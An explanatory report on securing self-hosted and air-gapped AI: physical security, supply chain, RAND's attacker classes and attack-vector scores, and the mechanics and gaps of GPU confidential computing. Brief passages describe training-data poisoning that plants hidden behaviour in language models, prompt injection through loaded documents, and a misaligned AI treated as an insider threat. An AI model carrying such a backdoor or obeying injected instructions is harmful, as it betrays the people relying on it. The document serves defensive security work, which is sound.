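# Security of on-premises and air-gapped AI systems: physical security, hardware supply chain and disaster recovery

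## What an organisation takes on when it runs AI on its own hardware

On-premises AI is artificial intelligence that an organisation runs in its own facility on hardware it owns or controls. The usual alternative is a cloud service, where the organisation sends its text over the internet to a company such as Microsoft or Google, which runs the model on its own machines and returns an answer. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run it. Running a model requires accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation (usually graphics processors, or GPUs), and an inference server, the software that loads the model and answers requests.

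A cloud provider does security work that its customers rarely see. It guards the buildings, vets the hardware, patches the software that the customer's applications run on and repairs what breaks. An organisation with its own machines has to do this work itself or pay someone to do it.

### Self-hosted, on-premises and air-gapped

A self-hosted model is installed and run by the organisation itself, though the machine may belong to someone else. For example, a company that rents a server from Amazon and loads a downloaded model onto it is self-hosting in the cloud. An on-premises system runs on the organisation's own hardware in its own facility, and it may still be connected to the internet. An air-gapped system is separated from outside networks, so data moves in or out only by deliberate, controlled transfer, for instance on a drive that someone carries in.

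"On-premises" and "air-gapped" mean different things, though people often treat them as synonyms. In 2024 Microsoft gave US intelligence agencies a generative model in an air-gapped cloud, one cut off from the internet, according to the University of Maryland's *CIA Adopts Microsoft's Generative AI Model for Sensitive Data Analysis*. The defence contractor BigBear.ai now sells a local device for work up to the Top Secret level that can run either connected or fully air-gapped, according to ExecutiveBiz's *BigBear.ai Expands DOW GenAI Platform, Sunsets Ask Sage*. Its operators can reach cloud models when it is connected and use models stored on the device when it isn't.

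Vendors have further blurred the line between cloud and on-premises systems by selling their clouds as hardware. Google Cloud (2025) announced in November that NATO's communications agency had chosen Google Distributed Cloud for an analysis and training centre. Constellation Research's *NATO to deploy Google Distributed Cloud* describes the product as an air-gapped version of Google's cloud that runs on the customer's site. In September, Google Cloud had reported that the UK Ministry of Defence had awarded it a £400 million contract. In such deals the customer keeps the data in its own building, but the vendor still writes nearly all the software.

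Organisations that do classified work have the least choice about running AI on their own hardware. In *Disconnected AI, more than just GPUs and open models*, written for the IT contractor DXC, Galpin-Swan (2026) notes that reliance on public cloud falls as the classification rises, and that at the highest level the whole system may have to stand alone. For example, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), a US nuclear weapons laboratory, reports that it moved its supercomputer Venado to a classified network in 2025 and then began running OpenAI's o3 model there.

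Hospitals run AI on their own hardware for reasons of privacy and law. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, a study across several medical centres, notes that proprietary models usually run in the cloud and so break rules that require medical data to stay local. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes its models' weights, so a hospital can run them in its own building. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, a literature review, describes real-world use of language models in health care as limited before 2025, but a legal analysis, *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI*, already examines DeepSeek's "large-scale deployment" in Chinese hospitals. The relevant laws in the United States and Europe are HIPAA, which protects patient confidentiality, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Neither forbids the cloud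 outright or requires an air gap, so a hospital that isolates its system for legal reasons does so mostly to make its compliance easier to defend to its regulator.

Some buyers want control over the model as well as the data. In June 2026, Palantir and the chipmaker NVIDIA offered US agencies open models that the agencies could run on isolated machines, train on their own data and keep, including the weights. This account comes from *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026), which relies on the companies' statements. Of the motives for running AI locally, cost has the weakest evidence. FedScoop's *What outer space teaches federal agencies about secure AI infrastructure* lists lower cloud spending as a benefit, and *The advantage of DeepSeek in local deployment technology bridges the gap* (Chang, Xu and Wei, 2025), a letter from neurosurgeons in Beijing, includes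 cheap adoption among DeepSeek's attractions. Whether a site saves money depends on how heavily it uses its machines, since a GPU server costs nearly as much to own when idle.

### An example hospital

A hypothetical hospital owns two servers with eight GPUs each. Doctors use them from terminals inside the building, on a network that isn't connected to any other. The servers run an open-weight model, meaning its publisher lets anyone download the weights, the numbers it learned in training. The model has 70 billion of these weights, also called parameters. At one byte (8 bits) per parameter, the file is 70 GB, which fits on a memory stick and can be copied over an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second office network in under ten minutes.

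The hospital has trained this model further on its own clinical letters, producing a set of fine-tuned weights. It also keeps a searchable store of patient records. When a doctor asks a question, software finds the relevant passages in the store and adds them to the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, sends pieces of real patient records through the GPUs all day.

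The US standards agency NIST has a map for such a system. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft with the number SP 800-239, divide an AI data centre into four zones. They have much larger sites in mind, but the zones carry over:

| NIST zone | What it does | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Runs the model on accelerators | The two GPU servers and the link between them |
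| Storage | Holds data and models | Disks with both sets of weights, the record store and the backups |
| Access | Checks users and takes in their requests | The login service and the gateway that the terminals talk to |
| Management | Configures, monitors and logs everything else | The administrators' workstation, the logs and the servers' remote-control ports |

In an ordinary AI data centre, the access zone faces the internet and fetches outside data, and Guo and Tomlinson expect the greatest exposure there. The hospital has cut off that connection, so its access zone consists only of the terminals and whatever staff carry in on drives. Isolation doesn't reduce the exposure of its management zone, because the same few administrators still hold the same powers over every machine.

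Guo and Tomlinson cover only the computing environment and leave the site perimeter, building, power and cooling controls, supply chain and staff to a separate effort. For the hospital, securing these is some of the least familiar work on the list, so the zones need a second look, from the floor upwards.

### Who secures which layer

Cloud providers publish "shared responsibility" models, which set out the tasks that fall to them and those that stay with the customer. The division depends on what the customer rents. With a rented server, the customer gets a virtual machine and installs its own software; with a managed AI service, the provider also runs the model. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, from Amazon's cloud arm, Microsoft and the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry body, in CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), agree on the broad outline:

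| Layer | Rented cloud server | Managed AI service | On-premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and power | Provider | Provider | Organisation |
| Servers and accelerators | Provider | Provider | Organisation |
| Firmware | Provider | Provider | Organisation |
| Operating system | Provider for the physical machine, customer for the virtual one | Provider | Organisation |
| Inference server | Customer | Provider | Organisation |
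| Model | Customer | Provider, though the customer should evaluate it | Organisation, except for how the publisher trained it |
| Data | Customer | Mostly customer | Organisation |
| Users | Customer | Customer | Organisation |

The last column varies little because, in Microsoft's words, on-premises "you own the whole stack". CoSAI's own table ends with rented servers and has no on-premises column, but CoSAI counts an organisation's internal infrastructure team as a "platform provider", which is a fair description of the hospital's IT department now.

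AWS lists physical and environmental controls as something its customers inherit in full. With its own servers, the hospital must provide the locks, visitor log, cooling and backup power itself. Hospitals already have guards and generators, but the generators may not be sized for two GPU servers, and the hospital may not have thought of the server room as a target. *Securing Sovereign AI*, by the security vendor TrendAI, warns that an attacker with physical access to a GPU server can extract weights, plant hardware or alter firmware, and so bypass nearly all the software controls. It also says physical security is often the most underfunded part of such projects, which is plausible, though TrendAI offers no measurement.

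Servers and accelerators can be tampered with on the way to the site, since their parts come from suppliers all over the world, and they can also be defective. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip returns a wrong arithmetic result without an error message, and report that many defective chips pass manufacturing tests. Google screens its hardware and adds software checks to catch these faults. A hospital with sixteen GPUs has no comparable testing team and will mostly depend on its supplier.

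Newer processors also offer a trusted execution environment, a mode that encrypts a program's memory and isolates it from the rest of the machine. Using this mode is called confidential computing. The chip can also provide attestation, a signed proof of what it is and what software it is running. Cloud customers can use these features to keep secrets from the provider's staff. The hospital has no outside provider, so it would use them to guard against its own administrators and against intruders, which may still be worthwhile.

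Firmware is the software stored in a device that runs before and beneath the operating system. Guo and Tomlinson rank threats to it among the most significant, because malicious firmware can survive a reinstalled operating system and even a new disk. They single out the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the server's board that administrators use to control the machine remotely. It can change startup settings, install firmware and switch the server off and on without involving the operating system. The defence starts with a root of trust, the hardware component whose keys and checks every later security check relies on. It verifies each piece of software before that piece runs. A cloud customer doesn't deal with any of this, but the hospital has a BMC in each server and has to change the passwords and install the updates.

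A customer who rents a virtual machine already patches its operating system. On-premises, the hospital also has to patch the physical machine's operating system and the accelerator drivers, and it has to bring every patch across the air gap before installing it.

Running the inference server is the largest job that a managed service does out of its customers' sight. The duties CoSAI lists for whoever serves a model include securing the interface, enforcing access rules, checking that the model file is intact each time it loads, and monitoring the outputs. Microsoft builds filters for harmful requests and answers into its managed offerings. A downloaded model comes with none of these protections. The software that runs the model is also a risk. Guo and Tomlinson recall that in December 2022 a malicious add-on package reached users of PyTorch, one of the most common libraries for running models.

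The hospital can check that its copy of the model matches the published one, but it cannot inspect how the publisher trained it. TrendAI cites Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant hidden behaviour in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The hospital's model is larger than any of those, so the result is only a reason for caution. The publisher of free model weights usually has no contract with the hospital, whereas a cloud provider is at least bound by one.

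Responsibility for data and users changes least. Microsoft lists data, endpoints (the devices people work on), accounts and access management as the customer's responsibility wherever the system runs. If a hospital handled these badly in the cloud, moving the system to its own server room will not fix the problem. The number of people involved does change. TrendAI points to the small group of staff who have access to training data, weights and live systems together, and in a hospital with two servers that group may be two people.

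CoSAI's central rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party, so that vendors can't blame one another after an incident. On-premises there are fewer vendors, and gaps in accountability appear between departments. The people who prepare the training data and the people who defend the network typically work apart, as TrendAI observes, and poisoned data looks like ordinary data to both. Even when the organisation owns the building, it can be unclear whether the facilities manager or the IT department is responsible for the lock on the server room.

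### What is secret

The 70 GB file of public weights is the largest single object in the hospital's system and has no secrecy value at all, since anyone can download it. Its integrity still matters, because an altered copy could give altered advice. The secrets are elsewhere:

- The patient records, both in the original text and in the searchable store. The store holds numerical summaries of each passage, which the search compares.
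- The prompts, since a doctor's question usually contains a patient's details and the software adds extracts from the record.
- The logs. Guo and Tomlinson advise operators to log queries and answers to catch misuse, which is good advice that also creates a second copy of everything sensitive.
- The fine-tuned weights. Guo and Tomlinson note that it is hard to prove that a model has not memorised sensitive information from its training.
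- The keys and passwords that encrypt the disks, sign the software and open the administrators' accounts.

Some of these also sit briefly in places that people rarely think of as storage, such as GPU memory. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if the system does not clear a GPU's memory after a task, the next user of that GPU may be able to read what is left. On a shared cloud machine, that user may be a stranger. In the hospital it would be another department, which is less alarming but can still be a breach of confidentiality.

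For an AI developer, the weights are the main target, because a thief who copies them gets the product of a huge investment in data, research and computing. RAND, the US research institute, made this the premise of its work on protecting weights from attackers ranging from amateurs to the most capable states. Developers also have to protect their know-how, which is less tangible. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, points out that this know-how is spread over code, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation can give some of it away.

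Patient records are more like that know-how than like weights, because stealing half of them harms half of the patients, whereas half of a weight file is nearly useless to a thief. Guo and Tomlinson mention that some high-security data centres could cap the speed of outgoing traffic, which is a sensible way to stop the theft of an enormous file. A cap does much less to protect a hospital's records, because a few megabytes of text can hold a great many diagnoses.

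Some sites have to protect a vendor's trade secrets as well as their own data. Los Alamos, for example, hosts OpenAI's o3, whose weights have not been published. An agency that buys a closed model to run on its own hardware takes on part of the developer's responsibility for securing it.

### The case for isolation, and the reply

*Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) makes the most direct argument for air-gapped AI. The paper comes from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, and the Air Force's AI programme sponsored it. Viggh and Tsagaratos argue that a cloud provider can see all of its clients' queries. They cite the leak of Samsung's proprietary source code through ChatGPT and the legal exposure of handing sensitive decisions to foreign companies. They also name prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, and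 hidden biases that could sway official reports or decisions. For defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure, they recommend running the model on a network with no outside connection.

A doctor's question to an air-gapped model cannot end up on a provider's servers. But any on-premises model, air-gapped or not, would have prevented Samsung's leak if the engineers had used it. An air gap around the hospital's servers does not stop a doctor from pasting a patient's history into a chatbot on her phone. CoSAI calls this "shadow AI" and makes the organisation accountable for detecting it.

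Isolation gives less protection against the other two risks. Hidden instructions in a referral letter work just as well inside the air gap once somebody has loaded the letter into the record store. Isolation does help by removing the attacker's easiest way of collecting the results. Hidden biases are in the model's weights, so they arrive on the same drive as the model.

Local deployment stops data leaking through the provider, but records can still leak from a disconnected server through a stolen disk, a careless administrator or an unlocked terminal. Some of the stronger claims for local models therefore go too far. IDA, a US non-profit that does defence research, advertised a tool for running models behind firewalls or air gaps "with no risk of data leakage", and *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios* calls local deployment intrinsically compliant with privacy regulations.

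One objection to isolation is that it moves the security work in-house without removing it. TrendAI argues that the attack surface changes but does not shrink. Galpin-Swan makes a similar point about engineering, arguing that after buying GPUs and hosting an open model, an organisation still has to rebuild identity, monitoring, policy and audit inside the boundary. Microsoft goes further and maintains that on-premises organisations probably leave some of their security duties undone for lack of resources. All three have something to sell, and Microsoft sells the cloud alternative, so its guess about other organisations' security deserves some scepticism.

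A hospital with an air-gapped network cannot send its logs to an outside monitoring service, so it has to monitor them itself. Its supplier's engineers cannot log in remotely to fix faults. Every patch, new model or batch of records has to come in on physical media, so the air gap opens a little each time. Nguyen (2026), in *Air-Gapped*, a paper for the security training company SANS, treats isolation as an objective that controls have to keep meeting, rather than the fixed condition that older thinking assumed. The hospital therefore has to check on a schedule that its network is still not connected to any other.

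## Expert threat models: which attacks are within whose reach

The hospital that checks its air gap on a schedule still has to decide whom it is guarding against. A threat model sets down in writing who might attack, by which routes and with what resources. Much of the later work on AI security starts from the threat model in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which covers only the theft of weights from developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their day. A hospital with a free model has a different problem, so it can't simply copy RAND's numbers.

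### How RAND produced its scores

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked for frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and four more had worked for one before. The rest were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. None of these groups is made up of people who run a model at an ordinary site.

The team used the interviews and published cases to list 38 attack vectors, which are routes an attacker could take to the weights. They fall into nine categories, from running unauthorised code to bribing or blackmailing staff. RAND included a vector if it found a real attack that had used it or, failing that, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or several of them testified to real attacks that had never become public.

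RAND also sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC) and defined a security level (SL) to match each one:

| Class | RAND's name for it | Roughly comparable to | A system at the matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: "can likely thwart" OC1 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: "can likely thwart most" of OC2 |
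| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access | SL3: "can likely thwart" OC3 |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from varied professions, a year, up to $10 million, state resources | SL4: "can likely thwart most" of OC4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5: "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of OC5 |

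RAND puts ten criminals with a million dollars in the same class of attacker as one resentful researcher because it thinks defending against either costs about the same. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, which is why its definition of that level is worded more weakly than those of the lower levels.

The team then estimated, for each combination of vector and class, the chance that one operation would succeed against one target. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, 2 means 20 to 40, 3 means 40 to 60, 4 means 60 to 80, and 5 means more than 80. RAND assumes that the target is an average technology company with SL1 defences. If a vector consists of beating a particular defence, such as a tamper-resistant chip, RAND assumes that the target has that defence.

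An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights. The scores also take into account whether the attacker would be willing to try, so a low score can mean that an attack is too hard or just too risky. Military takeover scores only 2 for the top states, although they could storm a data centre if they chose to. Each score describes the most capable attacker in its class.

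### Physical access, supply chains, air gaps and emissions

These are RAND's scores for the vectors that most concern a site with its own hardware, most of them under plainer names:

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital access to air-gapped networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Side channels, including leaked emissions (TEMPEST) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
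| Direct physical access to servers or other devices on site | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Rigged portable devices left for staff to find | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Access to the organisation's devices away from the site | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Defeating digital locks, cameras and alarms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Breaking open tamper-resistant hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Break-in by armed intruders | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
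| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Suppliers' services and equipment | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Outside code built into the organisation's own software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Vendors who can see sensitive data | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Attacks through suppliers get the highest scores here, 4 for criminal gangs and 5 for state agencies. But the category for services and equipment is very broad, covering GPUs, printers, wall wiring and chat software. It includes both a foreign intelligence service tampering with a chip and the thieves who reached the US retailer Target through its heating contractor. A 4 for gangs is plausible for attacks like the one on Target, but none of RAND's examples in this category involves a gang altering a chip.

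The only physical attack that RAND scores above 1 for amateurs is leaving a rigged USB stick or cable where staff will find it. RAND found an $80 stick that types its own commands and a $180 cable with a remote-control chip inside. Direct physical access is harder and usually means posing as a cleaner or talking one's way past reception. RAND gives both criminals and standard state operations roughly an even chance of managing it.

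Air gaps do well in RAND's scoring. A standard state operation gets a 5 for finding and using a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the vendor, against RAND's average company, but a 2 for digital access to an air-gapped network. The two scores measure different steps, so the difference is only a rough guide to how much isolation helps. Top-priority operations get a 4 for access to an air-gapped network, partly because data still crosses the gap on USB sticks and partly because an attacker can provoke an emergency in which staff plug in something they shouldn't. Staff also make mistakes unprovoked. One expert told RAND that automated tests on Secret and Top Secret networks find unintended communication about 300 times a year, though it isn't clear whether that figure is for one network or many.

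A side channel is an unintended leak of information from a working device, for instance through its power use or radio emissions. TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study and control of such emissions. RAND scores attacks that exploit these leaks at 1 for every attacker except states, probably in part because many specialists think side channels are too slow to carry a full set of frontier weights. An attacker could still use one to steal a key that unlocks the weights. RAND reports that its experts disagreed widely about these attacks.

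RAND singles out the vectors that score 1 for the three lower classes and more than 1 for states. There are eight of them according to its text but nine in its table, and five of the nine are emissions or physical attacks. By RAND's scoring, a site with no reason to fear a state can leave these vectors until last. RAND normally introduces a countermeasure at the lowest security level whose attacker scores above 1 on the vector it blocks.

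### What others have built on the model

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that began work in March 2025, wants AI developers to be able to withstand top-priority state operations by 2028 or 2029. The first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an adversary comparable to 1,000 people who have expertise years ahead of the public state of the art and spend years and up to $1 billion on an operation. This description matches RAND's OC5 almost word for word, so it shouldn't count as a second estimate. Both documents also thank Jason Clinton of Anthropic; Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud; and Vijay Bolina, who held the same post at Google DeepMind.

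Thiergart and colleagues consider a different target, a developer whose AI systems are close to doing its AI research for it. This would give a rival state more reason to steal or sabotage the models. Their draft therefore covers research code and the models' inputs and outputs in addition to the weights, and it addresses tampering and disruption in addition to theft. It also treats a misaligned AI model, one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend, as a form of insider, but it doesn't yet include measures specific to that threat. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo adds that no existing facility can make full use of frontier AI while defending it against operations of this kind. Nevo was the first author of RAND's 2024 report, so this assessment also comes from the same circle of experts.

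RAND's follow-up report, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, deals with developers' know-how. It keeps the five attacker classes, lists 44 attack vectors and defines five "insight security levels". The study's participants rated human and organisational weaknesses as highly feasible to exploit for every class, including amateurs, whereas the 2024 table gives bribery and extortion a 1 for the two lowest classes. The difference comes more from the asset than from a changed view of espionage, because an employee can give away an idea in conversation at a conference but cannot leak a terabyte of weights that way.

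Guo and Tomlinson based their list of threats on NIST's earlier threat analysis of scientific supercomputers, asking what changes when the machine is an AI data centre, with denser accelerators, different software and storage that often takes in outside data. Their list includes BMC firmware, silent data corruption, data left in GPU memory, poisoned software packages and malicious firmware in the UEFI, the software that starts a server before its operating system loads. Their document is still a draft, and its comment period closed on 25 September 2026.

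NIST's draft covers only the computing environment, so it addresses few of the 15 attack vectors, out of 38, that RAND lists under physical access, supply chain and human intelligence. Neither document covers an attacker who shuts down the cooling to stop the service, because NIST has postponed the building controls and RAND considers only theft.

### Who would want the hospital's system

RAND also sees no value in protecting copies of a published model from theft. Nobody needs to reconstruct the public model by querying it either, which rules out two of RAND's attack vectors. A user might still query the fine-tuned version to extract letters it has memorised. Otherwise, an attacker would be after the records, the hardware or a ransom.

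Amateurs and lone professionals mostly attack what they can reach over the internet. The hospital's AI servers aren't on it, so a burglary is more likely. RAND scores armed break-in at 1 for criminals, yet the case it cites is a Chicago data centre where robbers overpowered the guard and took thousands of dollars' worth of server equipment, the fourth break-in there in two years. The low score makes sense for the theft of weights, but GPUs have resale value, and a thief who takes a server for its GPUs also takes its disks. If the hospital hasn't encrypted them, the thief also gets its patient records.

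Criminal gangs have the most reason to pick a hospital deliberately, because they can sell records or demand money to restore a system. RAND's table doesn't cover ransom attacks, since the study excludes attacks on a model's integrity or availability. RAND mentions WannaCry, the ransomware that infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, many of them in health care, only as an example of an exploited software flaw. A worm of that kind can't reach the hospital's AI servers unless someone carries it in. Because the hospital brings in every update on a drive, rigged portable devices (rated 4 for gangs) are a more serious threat there than at a company that downloads its updates. Flaws in the AI software and bribery are also rated 4 for gangs.

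Insiders belong to the same class, and the air gap does not protect against them. RAND notes that SL2 does not account for insiders, although they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A clerk needs only a login to look up a neighbour. The two administrators can copy the whole record store, and a score for physical access is of little use in assessing someone who works in the server room every day.

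A state agency might want the records of soldiers, officials or their families. RAND cites the breach of the US government's personnel office, in which attackers based in China accessed tens of millions of security-clearance forms. It estimates that the leading states can run more than 100 standard operations a year. A regional hospital is unlikely to be the target of one, though a military hospital could be. The regional hospital might still be harmed by an operation aimed at someone else. In the SolarWinds attack, the intruders compromised a single software supplier and through it reached Microsoft, the Pentagon and many others. Such an attacker needs little extra effort to reach each further victim.

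The hospital also differs from the company RAND's experts had in mind. SL1 relies on cloud providers' data centres for physical security, including guards and locked halls. A hospital's server room starts without these, so it may well be easier to attack in person than that company, even though it is harder to attack remotely.

The emissions score also depends on how much data an attacker needs. Suppose a side channel carries 1,000 bits per second. At that rate the 70 GB weights file would take nearly 18 years to leak, but a 2,000-character page from a patient's record would take 16 seconds. The slow transfer rate is the main reason for calling weight theft by this route infeasible, and it doesn't protect the records. The hospital can still rank emissions low, but the reason should be that few people capable of such an attack would bother with a hospital.

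### How far to trust the estimates

Asking experts is better than counting known incidents, which would make state attacks look rarer than they are. Sophisticated intrusions usually go on for years before anyone notices, and many of RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Structured interviews at least draw on both people who have seen the secret cases and people who defend real systems.

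The scores are less precise than they look. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on the estimates they disputed. They first gave their own estimates and later reacted to RAND's tentative scores, which probably pulled them towards those scores. Some answered in words or ranges. RAND describes the published figure as "a conceptual 'center of mass'" of opinion, and gives no indication of the spread. On extracting a model's weights by querying it, opinions ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible, but the table shows only 1, 1, 1, 2, 3.

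Experts agreed most about ordinary hacking and about the three lower classes. For physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and access to closed networks, RAND reports "very varied responses". These are largely the same areas that NIST has put off, and they create the most new work for an organisation that moves its servers on-premises. Some experts thought SL3 defences would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an operation in OC5, the highest class.

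RAND's scores are hard to prove wrong, because nobody can count the failed attempts of foreign intelligence services against average technology companies. RAND did throw out claims that the evidence contradicted, such as an expert's view that an attack is infeasible when there are known cases of it. But evidence can hardly ever correct an expert who wrongly calls an attack feasible, because a lack of known cases could also mean that successful attacks stayed secret. RAND lists six reasons why its scores may be too low and, in the same passage, none why they may be too high.

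At the low end of the scale, RAND describes vectors that score 1 as "likely infeasible", yet a 1 allows up to a 20 percent chance of success. If an attack has a 10 percent chance and ten attackers try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 percent. Real attempts are rarely independent, because a defense that stops one attacker usually stops most others, and this lowers the combined chance. Still, a score of 1 does not justify ignoring crude attacks that many people attempt, and RAND notes that repeated attempts raise the odds.

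The estimates also date from 2024. RAND marked all five AI-specific vectors, along with social engineering (tricking staff) and password guessing, as likely to change very rapidly. Nevo expects AI models to strengthen attackers with few resources, and attackers to adopt the new tools faster than defenders. If so, the scores for amateurs and lone professionals are the most likely to be out of date, and a hospital relies on those more than a frontier developer does. The physical scores are probably less out of date, because AI gives little help to someone entering a building in disguise.

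For a site like the hospital, the order of the scores within the three lower classes is more useful than the percentages. That order puts rigged drives, suppliers and bribed staff well ahead of radio emissions, and the hospital has no better ranking to start from. The hospital can replace some of the experts' guesswork with its own measurements. For example, it can run the same kind of automated test as the classified networks to count how often a supposedly closed network connects to the outside.

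## Laboratory attacks by someone who can touch the server

RAND's experts gave a criminal gang roughly an even chance of reaching an average technology company's servers in person. Which data the gang could then read depends on where it is in the running machine, and ordinary servers leave data unencrypted almost everywhere except on disk.

### Where a running server holds readable data

At the example hospital, the server assembles each prompt, including extracts from patient records, in system memory. It then sends the prompt to a GPU over PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its add-in cards. The GPU's memory holds the model's weights and the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new word. When a model is split across several GPUs, they exchange partial results over NVLink, NVIDIA's link between its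 chips.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, list the prompt, the answer, the KV cache and the weights as plaintext in system memory and on these links. Privileged software or a person with physical access can read them there. On the H100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) normally has full access to GPU memory, according to ACM Queue. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, add that host administrators can freely read and modify it.

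Disks are the exception if the hospital has turned on disk encryption. LUKS, a standard tool on Linux servers, encrypts data before it reaches the disk, so someone who opens a failed drive returned to the supplier can't read the data. But a running server must keep the key in memory, and it decrypts files for any program with the right permissions, so disk encryption doesn't protect against a logged-in administrator or malware on that server.

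Burglars who unplug a server usually lose the disk encryption key, because memory chips lose their contents within seconds or minutes, or more slowly if someone chills them. But some sites store a key in a security chip on the board so that the server can unlock its own disks and recover unattended after a power cut. Thieves who steal such a server whole can switch it on, and then only have to get past the login. If staff must type a passphrase at each start, the thieves can't unlock the disks, but after an overnight power cut the system stays down until somebody arrives.

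### How confidential computing works

Encryption already covered data in storage and on networks. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), presents confidential computing as the way to extend it to data in use.

The protection starts in the main processor, which must support Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. Either one lets the processor run confidential virtual machines, which the rest of the computer cannot read. The processor creates a new key for each virtual machine, and a circuit in its memory controller uses that key to encrypt data on the way to the memory modules and decrypt it on the way back. The hypervisor and the host's operating system never hold the key.

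Attestation then lets an outsider check this setup before trusting it. When the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the software it loaded. It signs a report containing the fingerprint with an attestation key, which it derives from a secret inside the chip. Intel or AMD certifies that key, so the outsider can follow a chain of signatures back to the chipmaker. If the signatures are valid and the fingerprint matches the expected software, the outsider sends the virtual machine what it needs to start work, such as the key to the patient records.

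A GPU needs its own route into this protected environment. NVIDIA hasn't published a full specification, so Gu and colleagues, mostly at IBM Research, reconstructed the process on an H100 by instrumenting the drivers and watching the messages:

1. A small security processor on the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware before it runs.
2. The driver inside the confidential virtual machine and a controller on the GPU agree on a shared secret. They derive separate keys from it for each kind of traffic.
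3. The GPU blocks the host from its protected memory and from nearly all its control registers. When Gu and colleagues scanned the registers in this mode, 99.78 percent returned zero. Another 1,042 fields still returned values, and NVIDIA has not said publicly what they are for.
4. The GPU produces an attestation report. Its signing key traces back to an identity that NVIDIA burned into the chip at manufacture, and the report carries 64 measurements of firmware and settings for a verifier to compare with NVIDIA's reference values.
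5. From then on, the virtual machine encrypts data and places it in a staging buffer, a patch of ordinary memory that both sides can reach. The GPU copies the data out and decrypts it inside its protected memory.

Step 4 is awkward for an air-gapped site. In the process Gu and colleagues observed, the verifier fetches the reference values from one NVIDIA online service and uses another to check whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates. The hospital's servers can't reach either service, so the hospital would have to carry in copies of the reference values and the revocation list. The list would be only as current as the last delivery.

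The protection has gaps even if nobody opens the case. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU but leaves much of the surrounding bookkeeping data readable, so an attacker on the host can follow the activity and perhaps reorder or drop commands. They could not inspect the closed software that moves prompts and weights, and rated its security unknown. Asad and Grunseid later moved 8.25 GiB from a GPU to the host and observed the encryption library decrypting 8.44 GiB, which suggests that the bulk data is encrypted in transit.

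| Place | Ordinary running server | Confidential computing on |
|---|---|---|
| System memory | Readable | Encrypted |
| PCIe, between processor and GPU | Readable | Data encrypted, some control information readable |
| Memory inside the GPU package | Readable by the host | Plaintext, but closed to the host |
| NVLink, between GPUs | Readable | Readable on H100, encrypted on the newer Blackwell chips |
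| Disks | Encrypted if the site set this up, with the key in system memory | The same, with the key in encrypted memory |

Sources disagree about whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says Blackwell encrypts it, but at the time no cloud company offered the B100, the Blackwell chip in question, in this mode. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that weights are stored there as plaintext and that only access control keeps other software out, because encrypting every memory access would be too slow. NVIDIA's release notes do mention encryption on one Blackwell card, the RTX PRO 6000, for memory outside the GPU itself. The large data-centre chips have their memory inside the same sealed package as the processor. Reading it directly would mean cutting the package open, which Gu and colleagues say carries a high risk of destroying the chip.

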